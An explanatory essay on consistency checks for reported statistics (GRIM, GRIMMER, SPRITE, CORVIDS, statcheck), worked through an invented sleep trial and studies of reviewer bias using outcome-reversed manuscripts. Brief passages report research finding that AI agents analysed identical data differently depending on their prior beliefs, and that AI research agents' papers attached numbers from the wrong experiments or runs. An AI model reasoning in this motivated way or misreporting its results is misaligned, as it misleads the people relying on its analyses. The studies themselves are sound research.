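# Consistency checks on reported statistics and the hand edits they expose

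## How the numbers in a study report constrain one another

A consistency check is a calculation that tests whether the numbers in a study report can all be true together, without access to the raw data. Such checks work because most figures in a results section are calculated from the same measurements by fixed formulas, so if one changes, several others should change too. Researchers use the checks to screen published work for errors. *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics*, by Jung, Hussey and Elson, describes a growing number of software packages for these checks. It also mentions that Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, will soon require such checks in all these reviews.

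The same calculations matter to anyone who alters a study report on purpose. To test whether a reader, human or AI, judges welcome and unwelcome findings by the same standard, an experimenter might write a second version of a report with the opposite finding and compare responses to the two versions. If the experimenter types in the new numbers by hand, a reader who does these calculations may be able to detect the edit.

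### An invented trial

The running example is a small invented trial of fifty people who sleep badly. Half receive a treatment and half do not. Afterwards, each person rates a single item, how well they slept, with a whole number from 1 (very badly) to 7 (very well).

| Group | People | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 25 | 4.84 | 1.21 |
| Control | 25 | 4.04 | 1.31 |

Below the table stands the comparison: difference 0.80, standard error 0.36, t(48) = 2.24, p = .03, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.52.

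The mean is the sum of a group's ratings divided by the number of people. The treated group's 25 ratings add up to 121, so its mean is 121/25 = 4.84. The standard deviation (SD) describes how far ratings typically lie from their group's mean. To calculate it, one squares each rating's distance from the mean, adds the squares, divides by one less than the number of people, and takes the square root.

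The standard error (SE) measures the uncertainty of an estimate, here the difference of 0.80. It describes how much that difference would typically vary if the researchers ran the same trial many times with fresh participants. It follows from the SDs and the group sizes:

SE = √(1.21²/25 + 1.31²/25) = √0.1272 = 0.357, which rounds to 0.36.

Dividing the estimate by its SE gives the test statistic, t = 0.80/0.357 = 2.24, so the difference is 2.24 standard errors from zero. The 48 in brackets is the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the spread after the analyst computes two means from the 50 ratings. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the treatment made no difference and the test's assumptions hold. For t = 2.24 with 48 degrees of freedom, it is about .03, below the usual .05 threshold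 for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in 95% of repeated trials. With 48 degrees of freedom, the interval extends 2.01 SEs on either side of the estimate, so 0.80 ± 2.01 × 0.357 gives a range from 0.08 to 1.52.

### Rounding intervals

Dividing the printed difference by the printed SE gives 0.80/0.36 = 2.22, not the printed t of 2.24. This mismatch is not an error, because the printed numbers are rounded. The exact value behind each one can lie anywhere within half a unit of the last printed digit, a range called the rounding interval. A mean of 4.84 covers 4.835 to 4.845, and an SE of 0.36 covers 0.355 to 0.365. A consistency check should therefore use these ranges in the calculation. The printed difference and SE allow any t from 0.795/0.365 = 2.18 to 0.805/0.355 = 2.27, which includes 2.24.

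The range of possible t values depends on which reported numbers a checker starts from. The code in *rivets t test* starts from the means and SDs. It combines the smallest difference in means that rounding permits with the largest SDs, and then the largest difference with the smallest SDs. For the trial, this gives a t between 2.21 and 2.28. This range is narrower than the one calculated from the SE because a rounding error of 0.005 is 1.4% of the SE of 0.36 but only 0.4% of an SD of 1.21.

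The whole-number ratings narrow the possible range of t further. The sum of 25 such ratings must be a whole number, so a mean reported as 4.84 must be exactly 121/25, and the control mean must be exactly 101/25. The difference is then exactly 0.80, and t must lie between 2.23 and 2.25. If someone changed the printed t from 2.24 to 2.20, it would pass a check that divides 0.80 by 0.36 and allows for rounding, but it would fail both of the finer calculations.

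A test statistic reported to fewer digits is consistent with a wider range of p-values. *statcheck* (Nuijten and Polanin, 2020) describes software of the same name that recomputes p-values from the test results it finds in a text. The software treats t = 2.5 as any value from 2.45 to 2.54 and accepts every p-value consistent with a t in that range. With 48 degrees of freedom, those p-values run from about .014 to .018.

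### Redundancy, feasibility and agreement

The numbers in a report constrain one another in three ways, and each calls for a different kind of check.

Redundancy means that a reader can compute one number from others. In the trial, six numbers (two group sizes, two means, two SDs) determine the other seven: the difference, the SE, t, the degrees of freedom, p, and the two ends of the interval. A reader who knows the formulas can recompute these seven, so they are a good place to look for errors. Suppose someone makes a hand edit, a change typed into a table or text without rerunning the analysis, and turns the treated mean from 4.84 into 5.04. The difference should now be 1.00, t should be 2.80, p should be .007, and the interval should run from 0.28 to 1.72. If the editor changes only the mean, these five numbers no longer match it, while the SE and the degrees of freedom are still correct.

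Feasibility checks identify numbers that no data could have produced. If the treated mean were 4.85, the sum of the 25 whole-number ratings would have to lie between 25 × 4.845 = 121.125 and 25 × 4.855 = 121.375, a range that contains no whole number. The mean would be impossible even if every other figure in the report had been adjusted to match it. GRIM, a test of reported means, uses this reasoning. A related method, Heathers and Brown's SPRITE, searches for samples that would give the reported summary figures.

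Jung and colleagues write of configurations that are "impossible or implausible", and the two should be treated separately. An SD of 0.37 in the treated group is possible if 21 people answered 5 and four answered 4. Few readers would believe that result on a seven-point sleep rating, but their doubt depends on what they know about people and sleep. An SD of 0.30 with the same mean is impossible whatever one assumes about people.

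The simplest constraint is agreement. If a report gives the same quantity in two places, the two statements have to match. The trial's difference of 0.80 will appear in the results and probably again in the abstract; if the abstract has 0.08, one of them is wrong. The text can also contradict a table, as when a sentence says the control group slept better but the table shows a higher mean for the treated group. Checking agreement takes no formula, but the checker has to recognise that two passages describe the same thing, which can be hard in a long paper. FORRT's *Error detection*, a glossary entry from a project that teaches open research practices, lists summary statistics that are impossible for the sample size and p-values that do not match their test statistics. The first is a failure of feasibility and the second a failure of redundancy, and both are easier to check with software than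 agreement is.

### What an outcome-reversed copy is for

One of the earliest experiments with altered manuscripts accidentally contained a contradiction. In *Publication Prejudices*, the psychologist Mahoney (1977) asked 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* to referee a short report of a fictitious experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity undermines their later interest in it. Behaviourists, the journal's main audience, mostly denied that it does. One group of reviewers received results that supported the behaviourist view. Another received the same tables and figure with the labels and data of two curves exchanged, so that the results went against it. The introduction, methods and bibliography were identical.

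The second manuscript is an outcome-reversed copy, which differs from the original study only in the direction of its finding. Everything that should affect a judgement of quality stays the same. Two real studies with opposite findings usually also differ in sample, design and care, so a reviewer who prefers one may have spotted the better study. A matched pair rules out that explanation. Mahoney's reviewers scored the identical methods at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, when the results were welcome and at 2.4 when they were not. Their average recommendation on publication fell from 3.2 to 1.8.

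Mahoney had also overlooked a typing error. The methods section described eight children, split at random into triads, but the results table showed twelve. This fails on feasibility, because eight children cannot be divided into groups of three, and on agreement, because the two counts differ. Among reviewers who received welcome results, 25% mentioned the problem, compared with 71.4% of those who received unwelcome results. Given the 67 reviews returned and the sizes of the other groups, these percentages fit only one set of counts, 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14. The difference is large, but the groups are so small that one more mention in the first group would have raised the p-value above .05.

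The comparison is valid because both versions contained the typing mistake. If only the unwelcome version had contained it, reviewers of the welcome version would have had nothing to find, and a difference between the two groups would not have been evidence of bias.

*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a larger trial with the same structure. Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues had 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each assess one of two versions of a report of a randomised trial. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the positive version's methods more highly. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the team chose a question about antibiotics after surgery because either answer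 was equally likely to affect patient care. This rules out another innocent explanation, that reviewers preferred the more useful result.

Editing a report by hand can bring back the differences in quality that matching is meant to remove. Suppose an experimenter wants a copy of the invented trial in which the treatment did harm. She changes the difference from 0.80 to −0.80, rewrites the conclusion, and leaves the rest. The difference now lies outside its own confidence interval, t has the wrong sign, and the group means still show a benefit. A reviewer who objects to this copy and passes the original has applied the same standard to both. But the experimenter will count more criticism of the harmful finding, which will look like bias if harm is the unwelcome result. If the flawed copy has the welcome result instead, the criticism it deserves can hide a real bias toward welcome results.

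Dropping the justified complaints from the tally afterwards may not undo the damage. In Mahoney's data, reviewers' marks for methods had a correlation of .94 with their recommendations and .60 with their marks for data presentation. He suspected a halo effect, in which a reviewer's opinion of one part affects their opinion of the rest. A reviewer who catches a false interval may well trust the sampling less, too.

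Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, avoided the problem by changing only the variable names between synthetic datasets and keeping every number the same. Four AI agents analysed the datasets. In the medical task, they had to decide whether an exposure, either alcohol use or COVID-19 vaccination, caused throat cancer. The data contained a real harmful effect. One agent, GLM-5.2, found harm in every run about alcohol and in 12% of the runs about vaccination. Because the numbers were identical in both versions, a contradiction among them cannot explain the gap.

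Even when the evidence is identical, a reader who already has good grounds to think that alcohol causes throat cancer and vaccination does not can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same table. Yang therefore built a second set of data in which the true effect was nil and a poor choice of adjustment made the exposure look harmful. In the original data, all four agents ran more commands after reaching the sound analysis when the exposure was vaccination than when it was alcohol. In the second set, three of the four ran more when it was alcohol. The extra commands came when the sound analysis went against the agents' prior beliefs, which Yang treats as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning.

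With outcome-reversed copies, counting the errors that reviewers find is preferable to comparing their verdicts, because prior knowledge can justify doubt about a conclusion but cannot change a count of eight children to twelve. But counting errors makes a stray contradiction in one copy more harmful. A reviewer who searches that copy harder is more likely to find the contradiction, and the experimenter then cannot tell whether the higher count comes from the harder search or from the extra error.

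Even a harmless edit may change what a reviewer writes. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tests AI reviewers on altered papers, including some whose edits leave the paper's soundness intact, and measures how much the assertions in the reviews still overlap. This control provides a baseline for the effect of editing itself.

### What passing or failing leaves open

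A report can pass every consistency check and still be false. Anyone who invents fifty ratings and runs an ordinary t-test on them will get means, standard errors and p-values that agree with one another. Experimenters can exploit this by refitting, which means changing the data and rerunning the analysis so that every reported number is recomputed. The resulting copy of the report has sound arithmetic but describes a finding that nobody made.

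A report can also contain genuine numbers in the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by AI research agents whose working files were available. Roughly four in five of the claims without proper support matched a value in the files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The equivalent in the sleep trial would be to report a mean and SD for the treated group that came from another question on the same form. A check of the report alone cannot detect this, because the figures are possible and may be consistent with everything around them.

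A failed check is just as ambiguous, because a flag shows that some numbers do not fit together but not which one is wrong or why. Nuijten and Polanin describe researchers who run several tests and guard against chance findings by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. If the sleep researchers had measured three outcomes, they might have tripled their p-value and printed t(48) = 2.24, p = .09. Statcheck would flag this pair as inconsistent, even though the correction is a reasonable precaution.

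Mahoney's own results table fails a check. The mean methods ratings of 4.2 and 2.4 differ by 1.8, so a confidence interval for the difference should be centred on 1.8. The printed interval runs from .34 to 3.78, which puts its centre at 2.06. Rounding cannot explain the discrepancy, because the unrounded means could differ by only 1.7 to 1.9. The t value printed beside the interval is also 2.06, and all ten intervals in the table are centred on their t values. The interval's width is about right for the ratings, so most likely someone calculated the margin of error correctly but applied it to the t value instead of the difference in means. Centred on 1.8, the interval would run from about 0.08 to 3.52 and still exclude zero.

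## Means and standard deviations that whole-number data cannot produce

Suppose someone wants the sleep trial to show harm and changes the treated group's mean from 4.84 to 3.30, below the control group's 4.04. Like the earlier mean of 4.85, this one is impossible for 25 whole-number ratings. A total of 82 gives a mean of 3.28, and the next possible total, 83, gives 3.32.

### GRIM, a test for means

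*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) turned this reasoning into a routine check. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means, where granularity is the gap between neighbouring possible values. For the mean of N whole numbers, the gap is 1/N. The test multiplies the reported mean by N, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by N, and rounds to as many decimals as the report uses. If the result differs, whole-number data cannot have produced the reported mean. For the original treated group, 25 × 4.84 = 121 and 121/25 = 4.84, so the mean passes.

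Only the whole number nearest to M × N needs to be tested as the total T behind a reported two-decimal mean M. T/N rounds to M only if it lies within 0.005 of M, so T must lie within 0.005 × N of M × N. For 25 people, this margin is 0.125. When N is below 100, the margin is less than one half, so at most one whole number can fall inside it. When N is 100 or more, at least one whole number always falls inside the margin, so every two-decimal mean passes the test.

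The mean of whole-number data from 25 people can have only 25 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99, namely the multiples of .04. A mean with a randomly typed ending therefore fails the test with probability 1 − 25/100, or 75%. For any N below 100, the probability is 1 − N/100, which gives 50% for 50 people and 10% for 90. The digits before the decimal point make no difference. Even with a larger sample, the test can expose a report that contains several errors. Brown and Heathers calculate that with 75 people, one mistyped mean has a 75% chance of passing, but six have only a 17.8% chance of all passing.

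People who make up numbers do not choose endings at random, so the 75% chance of catching a made-up mean is only a guide. With 25 people, someone who likes round numbers would pass the check with 3.20 or 3.40 but not with 3.50, because a mean of 3.50 requires a total of 87.5, which whole-number scores cannot produce.

Brown and Heathers introduce the test with an invented study in which students drink either Kool-Aid or water and then rate, from 1 to 7, how far they believe that pigs can fly. The 28 Kool-Aid drinkers have a mean of 5.19 and the 27 water drinkers a mean of 3.87, but whole-number ratings from groups of those sizes cannot produce either mean. Later in the preprint, Brown and Heathers explain that the fictitious researchers had added 0.40 to one mean and subtracted 0.40 from the other, which turned p = .17 into p < .001. They also give the means that should have been reported,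 but the water group's, 4.27, is impossible too, since totals of 115 and 116 give 4.26 and 4.30.

### Items, percentages and rounding

To apply GRIM correctly, a checker has to know which whole numbers went into the mean. Many questionnaires ask several questions about one topic and average each person's answers. If the sleep researchers had averaged three items per person, the treated group's mean would come from 75 whole numbers instead of 25. The checker would then replace N with N multiplied by the number of items, and the share of random means that fail would drop from 75% to 25%. With four items, it would drop to zero. If the researchers had added up the items instead, each person's score would be a whole number and the checker could use N.

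Treating a scale with several items as a single item causes the test to flag means that are possible. *GRIM*, a guide to scrutiny, an R package for consistency checks, gives six hypothetical means from 40 people on a three-item scale. Three of the six fail if the checker assumes a single item. All six pass with the correct setting because 40 people answering three items give 120 responses, and more than 100 responses can produce any mean on the scale to two decimal places.

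A percentage with one decimal place is equivalent to a proportion with three, so GRIM can test it in samples of up to 999 people. Brown and Heathers give readers the exercise of checking whether 29.1% of 847 people could have endorsed a statement. This is impossible, because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%. In small groups, even whole percentages can be tested. For example, 70% of the 25 people in the sleep trial's treated group could not have slept well, because that would be 17.5 people.

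A mean can be rounded two ways when its exact value ends in a 5 just beyond the last printed digit. Thirteen divided by 8 is 1.625, which most people round to 1.63, but R rounds it to 1.62 because it picks the even digit. Brown and Heathers accept both. Such ties occur only when N is a multiple of 8, and accepting both values can then weaken the test considerably. With 40 people, it raises the number of acceptable two-digit endings from 40 to 60. With 80 people, every ending becomes acceptable, so the test cannot rule out any mean. With 79 or 81 people, it would still catch about a fifth of random means.

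Many reports give the total sample but not the size of each group, which makes the test much weaker. The scrutiny guide describes a study of 40 people with group means of 5.3 and 4.71. Two groups of 20 cannot produce the second mean, but Bauer and Francis, who investigated the study in 2021, found that groups of 23 and 17 could. If the sleep trial's report said only that fifty people took part, the edited mean of 3.30 would also pass the test, because 27 treated people can have a mean of 3.30 and 23 controls a mean of 4.04.

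GRIM does not work on finely measured quantities such as weight or reaction time, because their totals need not be whole numbers. The test depends on the step in which the researchers recorded the data. If they had recorded hours of sleep to the nearest half hour, the mean of 25 people would move in steps of 0.02, and half of all two-decimal endings would still be impossible. If they had recorded hours to two decimals, every ending would be possible. Sometimes the person running the test has to guess the step. Brown and Heathers checked one study in which people estimated in inches how far they stood from a live tarantula, and assumed that nobody answered in fractions. They were less confident that people used whole numbers in games where they offered each other up to five dollars, since someone may well have offered $1.50.

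### A survey of psychology articles

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 articles published in three leading psychology journals between 2011 and 2015. All the articles contained the word "Likert", the usual name for rating scales that run from, say, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They discarded 189 articles, mostly because these had no suitable data or only large samples. Of the remaining 71, 36 (50.7%) contained at least one mean or percentage that failed the test. Brown and Heathers rated the problems as minor in 15 articles, moderate in 5 and substantial in 16. In some of those 16, more than half of the testable figures were impossible.

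Half of the testable articles failed, but the share of all psychology articles that contain a wrong mean could be lower. The testable articles had small groups, and small studies may come from laboratories with less help in managing data. On the other hand, GRIM misses many wrong means, and an article counted as clean if its few testable means passed, so the share could also be higher.

The two then requested the data behind the 21 articles with moderate or substantial problems. For nine articles, they received the data or enough detail to settle the question. All nine had reporting errors, and eight had errors of the kind that GRIM detects. The mean itself was often correct. In six of the nine, at least some of the impossible means arose because the printed sample size was wrong or because some people had not answered the question. One author's spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells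 and included one group's mean and SD in the next group's average as if they were two more participants. One suspicion was unfounded because the checkers had mistaken a score made up of several items for a single item.

This confirms that the test finds real errors, but it is weak evidence about what caused the others. The nine authors had chosen to cooperate, and anyone who had invented figures would probably be among the other twelve. Of those twelve, five refused, two did not answer, one had left academia and could not be reached, and four agreed but never sent their data.

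### GRIMMER, a test for standard deviations

An editor who knows about GRIM could change the treated mean to 3.24 instead of 3.30. The mean would then pass GRIM, because 81/25 = 3.24. But the reported SD is still 1.21, and no set of 25 whole numbers has both that mean and that SD.

To see why, let S be the sum of the ratings and Q the sum of their squares. Squaring each rating's distance from the mean and adding up the results gives Q − S²/N. Since the SD is the square root of that sum divided by N − 1, the relation can be turned round to recover Q from the printed figures:

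Q = (N − 1) × SD² + S²/N.

Q is a sum of squared whole numbers, so it must be a whole number. The printed SD of 1.21 could have been rounded from any value between 1.205 and 1.215, so 24 × SD² lies between 34.85 and 35.43. Adding S²/N to both ends gives the range for Q. In the original report, S is 121 and S²/N is 585.64, so Q lies between 620.49 and 621.07, and 621 fits. With the edited mean, S is 81 and S²/N is 262.44, so Q would have to lie between 297.29 and 297.87, a range that contains no whole number.

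The sum of the squares must also be odd if the sum of the ratings is odd, and even if it is even, because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even. If the editor instead exaggerates the benefit by changing the mean to 6.80 and leaves the SD at 1.21, the sum of the ratings becomes 170 and Q must lie between 1190.85 and 1191.43. The only whole number in that range is 1191, which is odd, while 170 is even, so the pair is impossible. Raising the SD to 1.22 shifts the range just enough to include 1192, which is even, so the edit passes the check.

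This is the GRIMMER test, the extension of GRIM to standard deviations. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, discovered it by having a computer list the variances (squared SDs) that small sets of whole numbers can have and noticing that their decimals repeat. For five whole numbers, and dividing by N instead of N − 1, the list begins 0, 0.16, 0.24, 0.4, 0.56, 0.64, 0.8, 0.96. The decimals repeat because of the odd-even rule. For a given sum, Q can change only in steps of 2, so the variance changes in steps of 2/5, or 0.4. Whole-number means allow variances of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Means ending in .2 or .8 allow 0.16, 0.56, 0.96 and so on, and means ending in .4 or .6 allow 0.24, 0.64, 1.04 and so on.

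Current software mostly uses an algorithm that Aurélien Allard published in 2018. *GRIMMER*, the guide to the scrutiny package's version, says the algorithm first runs GRIM and then applies three conditions: Q must be a whole number, the SD calculated from that Q must round to the reported SD, and Q and the sum must be both odd or both even. The second condition adds little to the first, except when a value lies at the very edge of a rounding interval.

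The steps of 2 also determine how many wrong values the test catches. With the usual divisor of N − 1, neighbouring possible variances are 2/(N − 1) apart, while a variance printed to two decimals covers a range of 0.01. A randomly typed variance fails with a probability of about 1 − 0.005 × (N − 1), which is 88% for 25 people and reaches zero at about 200. Anaya had no formula, but the line he fitted to simulated results falls by the same half a percentage point per person.

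Most reports print SDs rather than variances, and taking the square root puts the larger possible values closer together. Near an SD of s, the possible values are about 1/((N − 1) × s) apart, so the share that fails is roughly 1 − (N − 1) × s/100. In the treated group this is 71%. For an SD of 0.80 it would be 81%, so an editor who shrinks an SD to make a result look more precise is more likely to produce an impossible value than one who enlarges it. For an SD of 2 the formula reaches zero at 51 people, which is also where Anaya stopped finding impossible SDs above 2 in simulations.

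If an editor changes the sleep trial's mean but leaves the SD at 1.21 and the sample at 25 people, only six of the 100 possible two-decimal endings pass both GRIM and GRIMMER: .04, .16, .28, .72, .84 and .96. But an editor can work out these endings as easily as a checker can. Lowering the mean by exactly one point, to 3.84, passes both tests because the SD would be the same if everyone had answered one point lower.

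GRIMMER loses power on multi-item scales even faster than GRIM does. *GRIMMER_test*, the manual page of an R function, credits Allard with an extension to such scales. The checker has to multiply the mean and SD by the number of items to work with whole numbers again. With three items, this makes the range for Q nine times as wide. In the treated group it would be 5.2 wide instead of 0.58, and any range wider than 2 contains both an odd and an even number.

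The test also assumes that the researchers divided by N − 1. If the sleep researchers had divided by N, they would have got an SD of 1.19 from good data, and GRIMMER would have flagged it. Anaya lists this mistake among the innocent causes of failure, along with typing errors and rounding in the middle of a calculation.

### The ends of the scale

A mean of 6.80 with an SD of 1.22 passes both GRIM and GRIMMER but is impossible in the sleep trial, where ratings stop at 7. For 25 people, a mean of 6.80 implies a total of 170, five points short of the maximum of 175. The SD is largest if one person accounts for all five missing points, answering 2 while the other 24 answer 7, and in that case it is exactly 1.00.

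The basic forms of GRIM and GRIMMER cannot detect this because neither uses the scale's lowest and highest values. The same mean and SD would be possible if the ratings had run from 1 to 10. *GRIMMER_test* can detect it if the checker fills in the optional settings for those values.

There is also a formula for a quick check by hand. If a scale runs from a to b, the SD cannot exceed

√(N/(N − 1) × (b − mean) × (mean − a)).

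For the edited group, this upper bound on the standard deviation is √(25/24 × 0.20 × 5.80) = 1.10, which rules out 1.22. The true maximum is a little lower because the number of people and their answers must be whole numbers.

GRIMMER can also pass an SD that is too small. With the original mean of 4.84, an SD of 0.24 gives a Q of 587, which passes because it is a whole number and is odd, like the sum of 121. But the most tightly clustered ratings with that mean are 21 fives and four fours, which have an SD of 0.37. *Recovering data from summary statistics*, by Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, plots all the possible pairs of mean and SD for a short scale, and the points form an umbrella shape. GRIM and GRIMMER detect pairs that fall in the gaps between points inside the umbrella, but they can miss pairs that fall outside it.

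### SPRITE, a search for a sample

The most direct way to show that a mean and an SD are compatible is to produce a sample that has both. SPRITE, which stands for sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques, does this by trial and error. The checker enters the sample size, the mean, the SD and the lowest and highest possible values. The program then works as follows:

1. It creates a sample with the right mean, usually at random and with whatever SD results.
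2. It picks two values, raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The total, and therefore the mean, stays the same. Moving the two values apart increases the SD and moving them together reduces it, so the program can steer towards the reported SD. It never moves a value beyond the ends of the scale.
3. It repeats this until the SD rounds to the reported one, or gives up after a set number of moves.
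4. To find more samples, it starts again.

For the treated group, the search could start from 21 fives and four fours, which have an SD of 0.37. Lowering a 4 to a 3 and raising a 5 to a 6, four times, increases the SD to 0.90. Lowering a 3 to a 2 and raising a 6 to a 7, twice, then gives two 2s, two 3s, seventeen 5s, two 6s and two 7s, with a mean of 4.84 and an SD of 1.21. A different series of moves gives the same mean and SD with one 2, two 3s, six 4s, nine 5s, five 6s and two 7s, which looks more like real answers. Each move changes the sum of squares by an even number, so the search cannot produce a set that breaks the odd-even rule.

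SPRITE has no built-in limit on sample size. Heathers and colleagues recommend it for groups of up to thousands. At that size, rounding hides any inconsistency that GRIM could find, but the ends of the scale still limit which means and standard deviations are possible.

A checker can also use facts from elsewhere in the report. CRAN's *rsprite2*, an R version of SPRITE, lets the user restrict how often a particular answer occurs. This can expose an edit to the text rather than to a table. Suppose the text of the sleep trial says that six treated people gave the top rating of 7. The other 19 ratings would then have to add up to 79. Even if those ratings were as close together as possible, Q would be 625 instead of 621, so at most five people can have answered 7.

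Heathers and colleagues found a contradiction of this kind in a 2003 paper on comfort food by the food researcher Brian Wansink and two co-authors. The men's average rating of steak or beef was reported as 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 77% of the men had reportedly answered 4 or 5. Even if only 76.5% of them answered 4, the lowest share that rounds to 77%, and everyone else answered 1, the average would be 3.295. At least one of the two figures must be wrong.

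### No sample, or only strange samples

A checker who finds only samples that seem strange has established much less than one who finds no sample at all, as in the steak example. Heathers and colleagues also give an example of this, from a 2012 paper by Wansink and colleagues on whether children take more vegetables that have attractive names. The 45 children in the control group took an average of 19.4 carrots each, with an SD of 19.9. SPRITE found no sample in which every child took 40 carrots or fewer. With a limit of 41 it found one, but nearly every child in it took either no carrots or 41. Higher limits gave less extreme patterns, but some children still took a startling number.

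A correction in 2018 explained that the carrots were matchstick carrots, each a quarter of a carrot cut lengthwise. Heathers and colleagues accept that this makes the large numbers realistic. The samples had seemed strange because of the checkers' assumptions about carrots. But the correction also changed every mean in the table, and the journal later retracted the paper.

For the same reason, a lopsided or two-peaked sample is not automatically suspicious. If the treated group in the sleep trial had a mean of 4.84 and an SD of 2.94, the only possible sample would be sixteen 7s and nine 1s. That split would be hard to believe for an ordinary question about sleep, but it might be plausible for a divisive moral question. Heathers and colleagues advise checkers to consider how the data arose before judging a sample's shape, and to look at what the samples have in common rather than at individual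 samples.

The share of strange samples also doesn't give the probability that the real data were strange, because SPRITE finds some samples more often than others, and the real data are one fixed set of answers rather than a random pick from those samples.

### Failed searches and complete lists

SPRITE moves at random and can get stuck, so its failure to find a sample does not prove that none exists. It rarely gets stuck on short scales. Heathers and colleagues ran one version three times at every sample size from 2 to 99 on a seven-point scale, and it found a sample in all 294 runs. Failures are more common when the checker adds many restrictions to a small sample, because fewer routes lead to a solution. If several runs find nothing, the SPRITE paper recommends a method that covers every possibility.

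The first such method was CORVIDS, which Wood (2018), in *CORVIDS*, developed with Sean Wilner. It treats the number of people who gave each answer as an unknown. For the treated group, with n₁ people answering 1, n₂ answering 2 and so on, the equations are:

n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ + n₅ + n₆ + n₇ = 25

n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃ + 4n₄ + 5n₅ + 6n₆ + 7n₇ = 121

n₁ + 4n₂ + 9n₃ + 16n₄ + 25n₅ + 36n₆ + 49n₇ = 621

The D in the name stands for Diophantine, the term for equations that allow only whole-number solutions. The program finds every solution in which no count is negative, trying all the values that rounding allows for the two totals on the right. If it finds no solution, none exists, provided that the checker has entered the right scale and enough tolerance for rounding.

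On a three-point scale, the sample size, mean and SD give three equations for three unknowns, the numbers of people who gave each answer, so each exact combination of mean and SD fits at most one sample. Wood tested the program on a published experiment with answers from 1 to 3, whose author had shared his raw data. For the first group, the program returned a single solution, which was correct.

Producing a complete list of possible datasets takes longer. In the comparison by Heathers and colleagues, SPRITE's running time grew roughly in proportion to the sample size, while CORVIDS's grew exponentially. A newer algorithm, CLOSURE, produces the same complete list as CORVIDS but faster. Nathanael Larigaldie wrote the original, and *unsum* (Jung, 2026) provides a fast version for R, last updated in September 2026.

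The *unsum* guide demonstrates CLOSURE with 130 people on a five-point scale, a mean of 2.7 and an SD of 1.9. CLOSURE lists all 5,359 possible samples. On average, 67 people answer 1, 48 answer 5, and only 15 choose one of the three answers in between. Because the list is complete, the real answers must have been sharply divided if the reported figures are right. A batch of SPRITE samples would suggest the same but could not guarantee it. CLOSURE can take too long on large problems, so the guide recommends SPRITE for those.

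### Edits to the sample size or the SD

An editor may leave the mean alone and change the number of people, perhaps to make the trial look larger. GRIM often catches this because the mean must also be possible for the new number. Among group sizes from 20 to 30, a mean of 4.84 is possible only for 25. The control mean of 4.04 is possible for every size from 23 to 28, because 1/N rounds to .04 for each of them. If the editor changed the control group's reported size from 25 to 26, its mean and SD would still pass both GRIM and GRIMMER.

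Doubling the group size never makes a mean fail GRIM, because any mean that 25 people can have is also possible for 50. But a treated group of 50 with an SD of 1.21 fails GRIMMER on the odd-even rule. Counting every person twice would have given an SD of 1.20, because the doubled sum of squared deviations is divided by 49 instead of 48.

GRIM does not use the SD, so it cannot detect a change to it, but GRIMMER can. With 25 people and a mean of 4.84, the possible SDs nearest to the original are 1.14, 1.18, 1.25 and 1.28, and a changed SD that falls between these values fails. SPRITE, CORVIDS and CLOSURE use the mean, SD, sample size and ends of the scale, so they find no possible sample wherever GRIM or GRIMMER correctly reports a contradiction.

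The table shows the results of checking several edits to the treated group. Any value not mentioned is unchanged from the original, which had 25 people, a mean of 4.84 and an SD of 1.21.

| Edit | GRIM | GRIMMER | Sample on the 1–7 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 3.30 | fails | fails | none |
| Mean 3.24 | passes | fails | none |
| Mean 6.80, SD 1.22 | passes | passes | none |
| 30 people | fails | fails | none |
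| 50 people | passes | fails | none |
| SD 1.10 | passes | fails | none |
| Mean 3.28 | passes | passes | exists |

An edited mean of 3.28 passes every check in the table. Two 1s, four 2s, eight 3s, eight 4s, two 5s and one 6 have that mean and an SD of 1.21, so the treated group's row is possible. But the edit puts the treated group 0.76 below the control group, while the line under the table still reports a difference of 0.80 in the treated group's favour and a matching t of 2.24.

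## Recomputing p-values and test statistics

If an editor changes the treated mean to 3.28 but leaves t at 2.24, the reported t is wrong, because it should now be −0.76/0.357 = −2.13. Recomputing t from the means, SDs and group sizes will reveal this edit. Statcheck will miss it because it recomputes p from the printed t and degrees of freedom, and t(48) = 2.24 still matches p = .03.

### From group summaries to t

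For two separate groups with means M₁ and M₂,

t = (M₁ − M₂) / √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂).

In the original trial, the rounding of the means and SDs allows a t from 2.21 to 2.28, so the printed 2.24 passes. Before calling a t outside this range wrong, the checker has to know which test the researchers ran. The formula above is for Welch's t-test. Student's t-test uses a weighted average of the two groups' variances. Both tests give the same t when the groups are of equal size. With 15 treated people and 35 controls, and the same means and SDs, Welch's test would give 2.09 and Student's 2.02. The checker can usually identify the test from the degrees of freedom. Student's test has two fewer than the number of people, or 48 for 50 people, while Welch's usually has a fractional value, 47.7 in the original trial.

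For some designs, the group summaries are not enough to recompute t. If the same 25 people had rated their sleep once with the treatment and once without, t would also depend on the correlation between the two ratings, which many reports leave out. With a correlation of zero, t would be 2.24, and with a correlation of .5, it would be 3.17. The summaries are also not enough if the researchers adjusted for age or earlier sleep quality, because the adjustment changes both the difference and its standard error.

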